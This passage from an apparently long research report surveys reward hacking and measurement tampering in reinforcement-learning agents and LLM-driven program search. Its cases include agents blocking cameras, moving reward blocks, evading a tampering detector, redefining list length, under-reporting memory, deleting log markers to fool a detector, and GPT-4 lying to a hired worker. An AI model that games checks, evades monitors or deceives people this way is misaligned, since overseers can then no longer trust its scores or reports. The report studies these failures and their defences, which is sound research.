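| Grasping the object | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Blocking the view of it | 90% | 0.90 | about 0.05 |

An agent can learn this behavior without representing the camera or the evaluator. In the simulated robotics tasks in the 2017 paper, the reward model received the agent's observations and actions, while the evaluators watched video. If the hand experiment worked the same way, the agent may never have received the camera's image. It would have learned only that certain hand positions, which were between the camera and the object, earned high reward. OpenAI writes that such policies "trick the evaluators", which accurately describes the effect but doesn't imply that the agent planned to deceive anyone.

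OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Without the lines, further comparisons would probably have reinforced the error, because the evaluators would have kept approving the false grasps. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish between reward models that learn from faulty human feedback and reward models that generalise poorly. The Atari models probably generalised poorly, but the hand's reward model may have predicted its evaluators' choices well.

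Here the misled instrument is a person. Nobody built human judges to measure one particular quantity, but that earlier difficulty is less serious in this case because the evaluators had a clear question to answer, which was which clip came closer to a grasp. The picture misled them.

OpenAI's post describes the behaviour in two sentences and an animation. It doesn't report how many runs produced the behaviour, how many comparisons the evaluators made, whether the hand ever grasped anything before it started blocking the view, or how well the hand performed after the repair. Later accounts cite the paper by Christiano and colleagues, but the hand doesn't appear in it.

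The account also doesn't show that false grasps fooled the evaluators from the beginning. Someone with a perfect view might still prefer a hand near the object to one far away, if neither was holding it. Correct judgements could therefore have brought the hand close to the object early in training, and the illusion could have mattered only later. The success of the depth cues suggests that the illusion mattered at some stage, but the five-step sequence above is a reconstruction.

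People can also give unhelpful feedback without misperceiving anything. Ibarz and colleagues found that human evaluators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, apparently to encourage it. The resulting rewards trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. The reward model had learned the evaluators' short-term preferences, and following them didn't lead to good play, so this case is closer to proxy gaming than to a misled judge.

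### More recent evidence

These experiments used the methods of 2017 to 2019, and their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. In 2024, *SERL* still warned that agents could exploit goal classifiers and included VICE as a remedy, but the warning describes a possible failure rather than a newly observed one.

Dharna and colleagues argued in 2026 that such failures persist in newer AI systems. They take the hand example from the 2017 work, and their more recent example of a misled learned judge is a language model that labelled programming puzzles. These examples support the general argument but don't show how often a current agent would fool a reward model or a human evaluator while learning to move a simulated body.

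They do report a related failure in simulated control, from researchers who tried to extend a 2020 method called PAIRED. The method trains three learners together. An adversary designs tests, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt them. The adversary's score is

score = antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward

This is meant to estimate how much the protagonist could still improve. The estimate assumes that both agents face comparable tests. In the control experiment, the adversary varied the resistance of a robot's joints during each attempt. It appeared to detect which agent it was testing, and made the task easier for the antagonist and harder for the protagonist.

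If both agents would earn 50 under equal conditions, the score, which is the antagonist's reward minus the protagonist's, should be 0. If the adversary's changes raise the antagonist's reward to 90 and lower the protagonist's to 10, the score becomes 80, although the protagonist is no less skilled. Both rewards are correct, but the difference between them no longer measures how much the protagonist has left to learn.

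The measurement uses the antagonist's reward as its reference, so inflating that reward comes close to tampering. But the adversary changed only the joints' resistance, as the researchers had assigned it to do, so "misled instrument" fits somewhat better. The researchers never fully established how the adversary told the two agents apart. The agents may have begun to move differently, which would have let the adversary respond to the robot's position without any label identifying the agent.

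## Do agents tamper when the instrument is put within reach?

The robot arm that fooled its image classifier could choose what the classifier saw, but it could not directly change the score the classifier gave. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *REALab* that simulated environments normally keep the reward outside the simulated world, where agents cannot alter it. If tampering is rare in such simulators, that may simply be because it is impossible there.

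Researchers at DeepMind built three environments that remove or weaken this protection: a tomato garden on a grid, a 3D world that stores rewards in movable blocks, and a puzzle in which a camera can end the game. In all three, ordinary reinforcement learning agents learned to corrupt the measurement.

### What theory predicts

In 2011 Ring and Orseau considered an agent with a "delusion box", which lets it change its observations before they reach it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reports that Ring and Orseau showed that any reinforcement-learning agent is vulnerable to the box. The learning algorithm maximises the reward the agent receives, so if using the box can deliver more reward than acting without it, the policy that maximises reward is to use the box.

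Everitt and colleagues have analysed such incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule they published in 2021: an agent has an incentive to control a quantity if and only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that quantity, to a reward that training maximises.

The invented boat that rams a buoy to rewrite its score can illustrate the rule. In a protected game, the only way for the boat to affect the score memory is by hitting targets:

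steering → targets hit → score memory → reward

A fault that exposes the memory adds a shorter chain:

steering → score memory → reward

The second chain gives the boat an incentive to control the memory without hitting anything. A diagram can show only that such an incentive exists, so the experiments test whether a learning algorithm will find a way to act on it.

The diagrams also suggest remedies, since removing an arrow removes the incentive that depends on it. In one proposal, current reward function optimisation, the agent learns models of the world and the reward, then improves its policy only inside those models. As Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, nothing the agent does inside the simulated world can alter the reward model outside it. The policy could still exploit errors in the models, as the controller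 trained inside a model of Doom did.

### A bucket over the head

Leike and colleagues built their tests on boards of at most 10 × 10 cells. In the tomato-watering task, the agent waters a plant by stepping onto its cell, and each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at each step. The reward at each step is the number of plants that look watered. One cell holds a bucket. When the agent enters that cell, it puts the bucket over its head, and every plant then looks watered.

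A second score, which the agent never receives, counts the plants that are actually watered. Suppose there are 12 plants and an agent that waters them steadily keeps ten wet on average. It earns 1,000 over an episode of 100 steps. An agent that reaches the bucket within five steps and stays there earns at least 95 × 12 = 1,140. About half the plants that were wet when it arrived will be dry 23 steps later.

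The researchers trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, 20 times each with different random seeds, for a million steps per run. They dropped the worst quarter of the runs, which left 15 per algorithm. Both algorithms learned to earn high reward from the bucket while the real plants did badly. The results are average curves, so they don't give the share of runs that ended with the agent using the bucket. If "worst" meant lowest reward, dropping those runs would also have hidden some in which the agent never learned to use it.

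The bucket wasn't especially easy to find, even on such a small board. Both algorithms explored more or less at random, and Leike and colleagues had to tune them a good deal before they maximised the visible reward well. Both also failed a grid version of CoastRunners, where they stepped back and forth over one rewarded tile instead of completing laps. That failure is proxy gaming, unlike the use of the bucket, which corrupts an observation.

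Entering the bucket cell replaces the agent's observation with a false one, which is closer to tampering than to misleading an instrument. The story suggests a misled instrument because a bucket leaves the eyes behind it unchanged, but the program has no eyes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes the agent as modifying its own observation, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tests language model agents on these gridworlds, labels the task "Observation/Reward Tampering". A language model may already know from its training text what a bucket over the head does, so its behaviour on this task is a poor guide to search without foresight.

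### Rewards stored in movable blocks

Kumar and colleagues wanted tampering to arise from the ordinary physics of a simulated world, without a special rule like the one for the bucket. Their platform, REALab, stores each reward as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push, carry or throw. The program sets the reward by moving the second block, and the agent learns from the distance between them.

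To write a reward of 1, for example, the program places the second block 1 unit from the first block's original position. If the agent has already pushed the first block 5 units the other way, the gap is 6, so this reward and every later one will read 5 too high. Moving the second block affects only the next reading, because the program then puts it back. Moving either block is measurement tampering by the definition used here if it raises the score. REALab is the clearest test of tampering among the three environments.

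Uesato and colleagues used the platform for a task called Unlock Door. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

A standard deep reinforcement-learning agent tampered in 78 percent of episodes. It went straight to the blocks and moved them, ignoring the apples. Its average true return was 1.0, compared with 14.8 for an agent that received the true rewards directly. The rewards it read from the blocks were on a scale about 300 times larger than normal.

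The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The agent with direct rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, yet it crossed this threshold in 6 percent of episodes, presumably by bumping into them. That gives a rough rate for accidents, which this report doesn't count as tampering because they didn't raise the score that the agent learned from.

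The 78 percent is less precise than the number of episodes suggests. Uesato and colleagues averaged over 5,000 episodes, but they trained most agents only twice, and the standard agent's rate varied by 20 percent across three training runs. Running more episodes helps measure how consistently a trained policy tampers, but each training run is only one trial of how often training produces such a policy.

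The researchers also tried to penalise tampering, using a neural network trained on labelled examples to detect it. They subtracted a penalty from the reward based on the network's estimate, and ended any episode in which the estimate passed 50 percent. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that wasn't in its training data. But an agent trained against the detector learned to evade it by turning back and forth between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. This agent tampered in 84 percent of episodes, and in 46 percent it did so without setting off the detector.

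The image classifiers in the previous section failed for a similar reason. The penalty did help with the agent that received direct rewards and so had no incentive to tamper, cutting the rate from 6 percent to 2 percent.

### Rating an action that the agent did not take

Uesato and colleagues then switched the agents to approval feedback, in which a supervisor rates how desirable an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account. The agent can therefore choose the action with the highest expected rating at each step and ignore later ratings. In these experiments the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, and it did not check for tampering.

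The approval still passed through the blocks, so an agent could raise an action's rating by moving a block at the same moment. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and requests a rating of the other. Moving a block still corrupts the rating, but the rating usually applies to a different action.

Uesato and colleagues give an example with two actions. The desired action has a true approval of 1, and the corrupting action has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. The table is for an agent that takes each action half the time.

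| Action | True approval | Average rating received when the agent asks about the action it takes | Average rating received when the agent asks about a separate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired | 1 | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Corrupting | 0 | 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With ordinary approval, the corrupting action appears better by 9. With decoupled approval, corruption adds an average of 5 to each action's rating, so the desired action keeps its lead of 1. The paper proves that the corruption cancels out of the expected policy-gradient update in the same way.

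The second table shows the results of two learning methods on Unlock Door. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the best one, while a policy gradient adjusts the action probabilities directly.

| Method | Ordinary approval | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Tampering in 26% of episodes, return 9.5 | Tampering in 12% of episodes, return 11.9 |
| Policy gradient | Tampering in 18% of episodes, return 13.4 | Tampering in 6% of episodes, return 13.7 |

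Decoupling reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering to the accident rate. The Q-learning agent still tampered somewhat more often, possibly because Q-learning also needs a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. When the policy favours the corrupting action, the agent tends both to take it and to ask about it, so it comes to associate high ratings with that action even though it draws the two choices independently. In the two-action example, corrected Q-learning favoured the desired action on more than 80 percent of steps in 98 of 100 runs. Without the correction it did so in 15 runs, and with ordinary approval in none.

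The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because some actions might raise only their own ratings. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is helpful. Some assumption is necessary, since Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that learning is impossible if corruption can take any form. If tampering replaced every rating with the same number, for instance, no algorithm could tell good actions from bad ones.

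### Camera Dropbox, move by move

An agent that throws a block in REALab can benefit at the next step, but an agent in Camera Dropbox has to set up the exploit several moves in advance. Farquhar and colleagues adapted the Camera Dropbox puzzle from a 2015 design by Stuart Armstrong.

The agent moves around a grid that contains two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The designers want the agent to deliver only one box, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can deliver the other undetected. It still earns the 1, and the episode continues.

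Suppose the honest route takes five moves, and the route that exploits the camera takes 15:

1. The agent spends four moves pushing the first box in front of the camera. It earns nothing and loses 0.04.
2. It spends six moves pushing the second box into the hole. It earns 1 and loses 0.06, and the camera doesn't see the box.
3. It spends five moves pushing the first box into the hole. It earns another 1 and loses 0.05. The camera now has a clear view, and the episode ends.

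The honest route earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and the blocking route earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85. But the first four moves of the blocking route only lose reward, so to learn it the agent must connect those moves with the points that come later.

The main experiments use value iteration, which calculates how much reward is available from every position. It repeatedly applies the rule

V(s) = max [r + V(s′)]

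where V(s) is the value of the present position, r is the reward for a move, s′ is the position that the move leads to, and the maximum is over the available moves. All values start at 0. After one round, a position one move from scoring has a value of 0.99. After two rounds, a position two moves from scoring has a value of 0.98, and so on. Each round carries the reward back by one move.

Eventually the position with the camera blocked reaches a value of 2 − 0.11 = 1.89, since 11 moves and two points remain. The move that completes the block still carries a 0.01 penalty, but it leads to a position worth nearly twice as much as any on the honest route. The first push, three steps earlier, gains the same advantage, minus the small penalty for each move.

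The horizon is the number of rounds ahead over which the agent optimises. The table gives the best return from the starting position in this invented layout, counting only rewards within that horizon.

| Moves within the horizon | Honest route | Blocking route | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | −0.01 per move | −0.01 per move | Neither |
| 5 to 14 | 0.95 | At most 0.90 | Honest |
| 15 or more | 0.95 | 1.85 | Blocking |

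Farquhar and colleagues found that agents in their puzzle failed the task, did it as intended or blocked the camera, depending on the horizon and the quality of the guidance. Longer horizons made blocking more likely.

Value iteration works from the complete rules of the environment, so it is closer to planning than to selection without foresight. It is bound to find the exploit if doing so increases the reward and the horizon is long enough. Farquhar and colleagues also trained a neural network with PPO, a policy-gradient method that learns by trial and error. If a box happens to end up in front of the camera and both boxes then go in, PPO's update strengthens the blocking moves along with the scoring ones. An evolutionary algorithm would link blocking to reward even more crudely, because it scores the whole episode and copies all of the winner's behavior.

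*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the PPO figures from data that the original team released. By the end of training, the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 percent of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. Heath describes the original results as averages of ten trials with about a million training steps. He did not retrain these agents at full length, so his figures confirm the contents of the released data but are not an independent replication.

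The camera works throughout and correctly records its view, in which no box enters the hole. Farquhar and colleagues describe the task as tampering with the reward mechanism, but this report classes it as a misled instrument, like the human evaluators who saw a robot hand in front of an object. The points are accurate too, since two boxes did go in, and the false reading was the one that should have stopped the game.

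### What changes when the agent optimises one step at a time

MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, stops later rewards from reaching the early moves. The agent chooses each action to maximise

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated it from a policy that does the task as intended.

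In the invented layout, the first honest move has a reward of -0.01 and leads to a position worth 0.96 under that policy, for a total of 0.95. Suppose the first push towards the camera also has a reward of -0.01 and leads to a position worth 0.94, because honest delivery from there would take six more moves. The push then totals 0.93, so the agent takes the honest move. Neither total includes the second box's reward, because it comes after the first move and the approving policy wouldn't collect it.

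In the released PPO data, the MONA agent blocked the camera in 0.0 percent of cases and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent. With value iteration, a single-step agent guided by perfect approval also never learned to block. Adding random errors to the approval made single-step agents less reliable. The margin between honest and blocking moves can be as small as 0.02, as in the example, so modest errors could reverse it. A somewhat longer horizon restored good performance, and even with large errors the researchers could find a horizon that avoided the exploit.

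Farquhar and colleagues prove a corresponding result with causal diagrams. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent's incentive covers only the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to influence the approval and to use any exploit that yields reward within a single step.

That exception mattered in the REALab experiments, where the agents with ordinary approval also optimised one step at a time but still tampered in 18 to 26 percent of episodes. They gathered apples as intended and didn't look for blocks, but when their route took them next to one, they picked it up or threw it. Single-step optimisation therefore seems to remove the incentive to prepare an exploit, but not to use one that is already within reach.

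The protection also depends on approval being independent of results. In another MONA task, a language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them. When the researchers based approval on how a frozen copy of the decision-maker performed with each summary, the model learned to pass on forbidden information through the summaries' tone.

Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with classifiers trained to predict intended and exploitative behaviour. None of his agents returned to blocking the camera at a high rate. The best agent showed no blocking, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with the original million, and attributes the failures to too little training. An agent that has hardly learned to deliver one box is unlikely to have learned the longer route that delivers two, so the absence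 of blocking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

### Were the exploits too easy to find?

All three environments are small, and their designers deliberately included exploits for agents to find. Kumar and colleagues report that in several experiments they had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples, because agents didn't explore enough to discover tampering when the blocks were too far away. The 78 percent therefore depends partly on where the researchers put the blocks, and the same algorithm might have kept collecting apples indefinitely in a larger room.

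Kumar and colleagues reply that REALab is a "valid but incomplete unit test", meaning a small check on one part of a program. A failure should worry anyone planning to use the algorithm where tampering is possible, though an algorithm that passes may still fail elsewhere. They also argue that tampering is easier to avoid in REALab than in many real applications. An agent can collect every apple without touching a block, whereas an automated assistant can't do its job without interacting with the person who rates it. Leike and colleagues similarly defend their gridworlds as minimal checks that can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. Farquhar and colleagues add that exploits in realistic settings are complex and hard to predict, which makes them hard to study in controlled experiments.

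These replies justify using the environments to test algorithms, but the results still aren't estimates of how often tampering occurs, because each rate depends on how close the exploit was, how much reward it gave and how long the agent trained. Kumar and colleagues' argument about real applications could well be right, but it rests on their judgement of how such systems would work, which they acknowledge is subjective.

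Leike and colleagues also consider whether the tests are unfair to the agent. The reward doesn't distinguish a bucket that hides dry tomatoes from a sprinkler that waters them all, so the agent can't know to avoid the bucket. They answer that real reward functions will contain similar mistakes, and that some methods can help, such as letting an agent learn about a state's reward from somewhere other than that state. The objection does correctly explain how the exploit arises, since an algorithm that can't tell the bucket from a sprinkler will learn to use either one.

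## What changes when a language model proposes the variations?

In LLM-driven evolutionary search, a large language model writes variations of a program and an automatic evaluator scores them. Selection still depends only on the score, as it did in GenProg, but the variations no longer have to be random. Unlike the agents in the tomato garden, the model has learned from its training text what buckets and sprinklers do, and what tests, clocks and lists are.

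### How AlphaEvolve searches

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with it over three months. The user supplies a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that returns scores. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe the loop that AlphaEvolve and similar systems then repeat hundreds or thousands of times:

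1. The system picks one or more parent programs from the population, favouring high scorers.
2. It puts their code into a prompt, together with the problem description and a request for improvements.
3. The language model replies with edits to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and computes its score.
5. A database stores the program and its score, so that the program can become a parent in turn.

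Unlike GenProg, which worked only with code already in the program, a language model can add code that appears nowhere in the parent, and it can add many lines at once.

AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, which rules out the most direct kind of tampering, but the function still has to accept whatever the candidate program returns. One mathematician reported that the system had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". Python, the language of these programs, finds an object's length by running code that belongs to the object, so a program can define its own kind of list whose length code returns any whole number.

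Suppose the task is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one, and the evaluator uses the length of the list of spheres as the score. A list of 12 spheres would normally score 12, but if it were redefined to give its length as 1,000, it would score 1,000. This example is invented because the user's remark doesn't explain how the score depended on length.

If the new class applied only to the candidate's own answer, as the remark suggests, this is a case of a misled instrument, because the unchanged evaluation function received an object that supplied a false length. Replacing the list type that the evaluator used for its own calculations would have been tampering. Bäuerle and colleagues also mention programs that got a high score by returning an unexpected data type. They call such exploits a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments but give no rate, and the list example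 comes from one user's description.

### A cache policy that discarded nothing

When a language model processes a long document, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a memory called the KV cache. Discarding some of these results saves memory but may reduce accuracy. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for choosing what to discard. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source engine that resembles AlphaEvolve, and scored each rule by a model's average accuracy on a set of long-document tasks.

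Two of the four runs in one experiment scored 95.6, the same as with nothing discarded. The researchers checked which tokens the two policies kept and found that both kept all of them. The code was supposed to rearrange the token positions so that the k most important came last, then return only the last k. A mutation had dropped the five characters that selected the last k, so the function returned every position.

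Discarding 88 percent of the cache should leave 491 tokens of a 4,096-token document in memory, but the evaluator never checked that policies kept to this limit. After the researchers added that check and restored the missing characters, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. ChunkKV, an existing human-designed policy, scored 69.2, so neither run had improved on it.

The accuracy figures were correct, since a model with its whole cache scores about 95.6. The exploit was proxy gaming because the evaluator left out half of what the researchers wanted, much like the tests that accepted GenProg's empty list as a sorted one.

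A later failure in the same study involved the same edit in a different place. In a run of 1,500 iterations, the best program at iteration 1,073 scored 90.7 with 83 percent of the cache discarded. It used the same three signals as the policy that Poudel and colleagues ultimately recommend. By iteration 1,264, a program scoring 95.6 had replaced it. The new program was again missing the five characters, this time from a function that code comments marked as locked. OpenEvolve's editing software did not enforce the lock.

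This second failure is harder to classify. The locked function would be part of any finished policy, which is a reason to treat the two failures alike. But during the search, it was a fixed part of the test that held every candidate to the same memory limit, and the candidate raised its score by changing it. Measurement tampering is therefore the better description, though it is less certain here than for GenProg's deleted answer files.

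### Fifty heuristics that under-reported their memory

*VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) also evolved caching rules, but for caches that keep recently used data available for fast access. A later version of the paper describes a preliminary trial with Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The model wrote complete caching programs for a simulator, and the search included the better ones in later prompts to the model.

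Each program had to report how many bytes of bookkeeping it stored for each cached object, so the simulator could charge those bytes against the memory budget. According to one passage in the paper, all 50 programs added bookkeeping and under-reported it. Another passage attributes the under-reporting to several of the programs and gives an example of 16 bytes declared against up to 40 used. The programs appeared to perform 3 to 5.1 percent better than a simple policy that discards the oldest object first, but part of that gain came from undeclared memory.

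The benefit of such an error depends on the objects' size. The table assumes a budget of one million bytes and the figures of 16 and 40 bytes.

| Size of each object | Objects that fit with 40 bytes declared | Objects that fit with 16 bytes declared | Extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bytes | 7,142 | 8,620 | 21% |
| 1,000 bytes | 961 | 984 | 2.4% |
| 4,096 bytes | 241 | 243 | 0.8% |

The candidate supplied a false figure and the simulator's accounting processed it as designed, so this is a misled instrument, like a shop scale that subtracts whatever container weight the customer states.

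### Sakana AI's two accounts

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI described exploits in two of its systems. One, the AI CUDA Engineer, evolved programs for graphics chips and scored them on speed if their output matched a reference program's. After announcing large speed-ups, the company reported that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. The timing may still have been accurate, because a program that skips the work does finish early. The programs misled the check if they returned a correct answer that was already in memory, and tampered with it if they altered memory that the check relied on.

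The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions. Some versions produced false logs of tests they had never run. Sakana AI's researchers then set the system to reduce this behaviour and scored it with a detector that used markers in the logs to check whether the agent had really used a tool. One version removed the markers, and the detector reported success although the problem remained. This is a clear case of measurement tampering, because the version changed the record used to calculate its score.

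Rainbow Teaming, a search that evolves prompts meant to draw unsafe answers from language models, also produced candidates that fooled its evaluator.

### Telling a lucky edit from an informed one

A language model's knowledge can make an exploit more likely even when the model isn't trying to produce one. A model that has seen thousands of custom list classes may write another for convenience, and selection will keep it if it happens to inflate the score. Calling an exploit deliberate is the stronger claim that the model wrote the edit because it would fool the evaluator.

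The size of an edit may explain part of the difference. Suppose a random mutation has a 1 in 200 chance of making any particular change, and an exploit adds nothing to the score until all its parts are in place. The table gives the chance that at least one of 1,500 random candidates contains the whole exploit, if each candidate gets as many mutations as the exploit needs.

| Changes needed at once | Chance for each candidate | Chance of appearing among 1,500 candidates |
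|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1 in 40,000 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 1 in 8 million | 0.02% |

Dropping the five characters from the cache policy is a single deletion, so random variation could easily have found it. The redefined list needed at least a new class, a false length function and an answer that used the class. Random editing would almost never assemble these parts, and GenProg's edits could not have produced them unless they were already in the program. The list is therefore good evidence of informed variation, but weaker evidence that the model planned the exploit, because nobody has published the code or the model's output from that run.

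Other details of the cache study suggest carelessness. Earlier in the same run, an edit had cut a locked data structure from 22 fields to 5, and Poudel and colleagues report no gain from it. A model that changes locked code whether or not the change helps is probably not looking for weaknesses in the evaluator. It isn't clear whether the model had been told to leave that code alone. Poudel and colleagues write in one part of the paper that the default prompt never mentioned the markers, but in another they describe a prompt that asked for changes to the editable region.

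The under-reported memory is more ambiguous. Every error favoured the candidate, which looks suspicious, but a programmer who adds bookkeeping and forgets to update the declared figure will always err in that direction. If all 50 programs under-reported memory, the first did so before any selection had taken place. Dwivedula and colleagues describe the behaviour both as exploiting a gap in the evaluation and as a bug.

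They then repeated the experiment with the same model as a coding agent, which could read the simulator's source code and run tests before submitting a program. The agent's ten programs beat the simple policy by 36.4 to 46.8 percent, and none used the memory loophole. If the under-reporting had been a strategy, better access to the evaluator should have made it easier, so a misunderstanding of the simulator explains the difference more naturally. Several programs did overwrite a field they were only supposed to read, but the paper does not report that this raised their scores.

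A model's stated reasoning could provide more direct evidence. Dharna and colleagues recount a safety test in which GPT-4 needed a hired worker to solve a puzzle that blocks automated visitors to a website. The model wrote in its reasoning, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Researchers had suggested hiring someone, but the model came up with the lie itself. If a model wrote a similar passage about an evaluator just before exploiting it, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

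None of the search cases includes such a passage, and the model that edited the locked cache code ran with its reasoning switched off. Even recorded reasoning that doesn't mention an exploit proves little, because a model may not write out everything that affects its answer. Code comments have the same weakness. A comment noting that the evaluator checks only the length of a list would be strong evidence, but an ordinary comment beside an exploit fits either explanation.

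A more informative experiment would compare sources of variation. Starting from the same parent programs and using the same evaluator, researchers could produce 1,000 variants by random editing and 1,000 with a language model, then count the exploits before selection. This would show how much the model's knowledge contributes. To test whether the model responds to the weakness itself, they could repair the evaluator, show the model the repaired version and count how often it still writes the exploit. A fall from 20 in 1,000 variants to 1 would suggest that the model had been responding to the weakness, while a fall from 20 to 19 would suggest that it writes the same code whether or not the exploit works.

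None of these studies ran that experiment, but two results come close. The OpenAI researchers whose Minecraft agent collected phantom crafting tables also trained an agent from a different model, one that had learned only from the first few minutes of human games. Dharna and colleagues report that this agent did not exploit the glitch, possibly because it had a stronger habit of making tables properly. So prior knowledge can steer a search away from an exploit as well as towards one.

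The other result comes from Ishibashi and colleagues, whose system, Vesper, uses coding agents to write the variations. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. After each program was scored, a second agent inspected it and flagged it if it exploited the evaluator. The second agent flagged 7.8 and 16.6 percent of the programs from gpt-5.2-codex in two versions of the experiment, and none of those from the cheaper gpt-5.1-codex-mini.

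Flagged programs could not become parents, so most of these exploits must have been new proposals rather than copies of earlier ones. This suggests that the model was their source. The paper concludes that more capable models produce more exploits, which fits the argument by Dharna and colleagues that models trained on internet text give search a richer set of tools for exploiting its objectives. But the paper's conclusion rests on two models, one task and two runs per condition. The paper also doesn't describe the exploits, so they can't be sorted into the four categories.

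### How well the defences worked

Before an AlphaEvolve run began, a critique agent examined each proposed evaluation function. The agent was a language model with a prompt listing exploits that the development team had already seen. Users could also try the function on a few programs before committing to a search that might last days. Bäuerle and colleagues judge the critique effective at catching common exploits, but others still appeared often during the runs. They report no counts of exploits with and without it. A list of known exploits is unlikely to help much against a new one, and users described the exploits they met as hard to foresee.

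Nobody could read thousands of long programs, so the mathematicians did much of the remaining work by looking at pictures of the packings, graphs and other objects the programs produced. One recalled that often, when a run seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". The mathematicians typically ran short experiments first, closed any loopholes they found and started again.

An evaluator check written for a specific exploit takes little code and blocks that exploit almost completely. One line can count the tokens that a policy keeps and reject every program that keeps them all. This check would also have stopped the second cache failure, so that run presumably lacked it. Poudel and colleagues also propose a change of about ten lines to make OpenEvolve reject edits to locked code.

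Dwivedula and colleagues go further and remove most of the program from the model's control. In their main system, the model writes only a function that assigns a value to each cached object, and fixed, human-written code handles eviction and memory accounting. A candidate may still be a poor policy, but it cannot misreport its memory use. This restriction also prevents the search from inventing a new mechanism. A small interface is not enough by itself to prevent exploits, since the first cache exploit arose in one of only two functions that candidates were meant to supply.

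In the circle-packing task, simple geometry provides a check. The circles don't overlap, so their areas add up to at most 1, the area of the square. For a given total area the radii add up to the most when the circles are equal, so the sum can't exceed

26 × √(1/26π) ≈ 2.88

Without an inspector, the searches with gpt-5.2-codex produced scores above ten billion. The researchers later discarded every score above 3, since any score that high must be false. This test can't catch an exploit that produces a plausible score, such as 2.7, so an inspector could be more useful for those exploits.

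The table shows the best valid score with and without Vesper's inspector. AlphaEvolve's best score is about 2.636. In half the conditions, the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Could consult earlier attempts | Programs flagged | Best score with inspector | Best score without inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.6311 | 2.6360 |
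| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.6360 | 2.6360 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.6123 | 2.6360 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.6272 | 2.6359 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that inspection improved the results for gpt-5.2-codex, but the best scores don't show an improvement. Inspection used part of a fixed budget, and the inspected searches with that model produced about a quarter fewer programs. The uninspected searches did surprisingly well, given how parents were chosen. Programs were kept in five separate populations, called islands. Each island held at most five programs and drew 70 percent of its parents from the top fifth, which is a single program, so one program with an impossible score could have supplied most of an island's parents. The good packings may have appeared before the exploits did, or descended from the other 30 percent of parents.

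Nobody measured how often the inspector was wrong. It was gpt-5.1-codex-mini in every condition, so it may have missed subtle exploits in the stronger model's code. It may also have missed exploits in programs that the same model wrote, though this is somewhat less likely because gpt-5.1-codex-mini never produced an impossible score in the uninspected runs.

Scoring a program on held-out data, which the search did not use for selection, is a standard defence against programs that suit only their training examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One set of errors guided the search while the researchers tracked another. Much of the progress held up on the second set, as the search closed about half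 the gap between the starting design and a perfect probe.

Wider tests on held-out data also revealed a weakness. The search had been scored on attacks hidden in long documents but not on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In one comparison, the evolved design missed 30 percent of the long-document attacks, while a plain version of the design it started from missed 92 percent. However, the evolved design missed 47 percent of the jailbreaks, while the plain version missed 2 percent. The tests exposed a gap in the search's objective, not a corrupted measurement.

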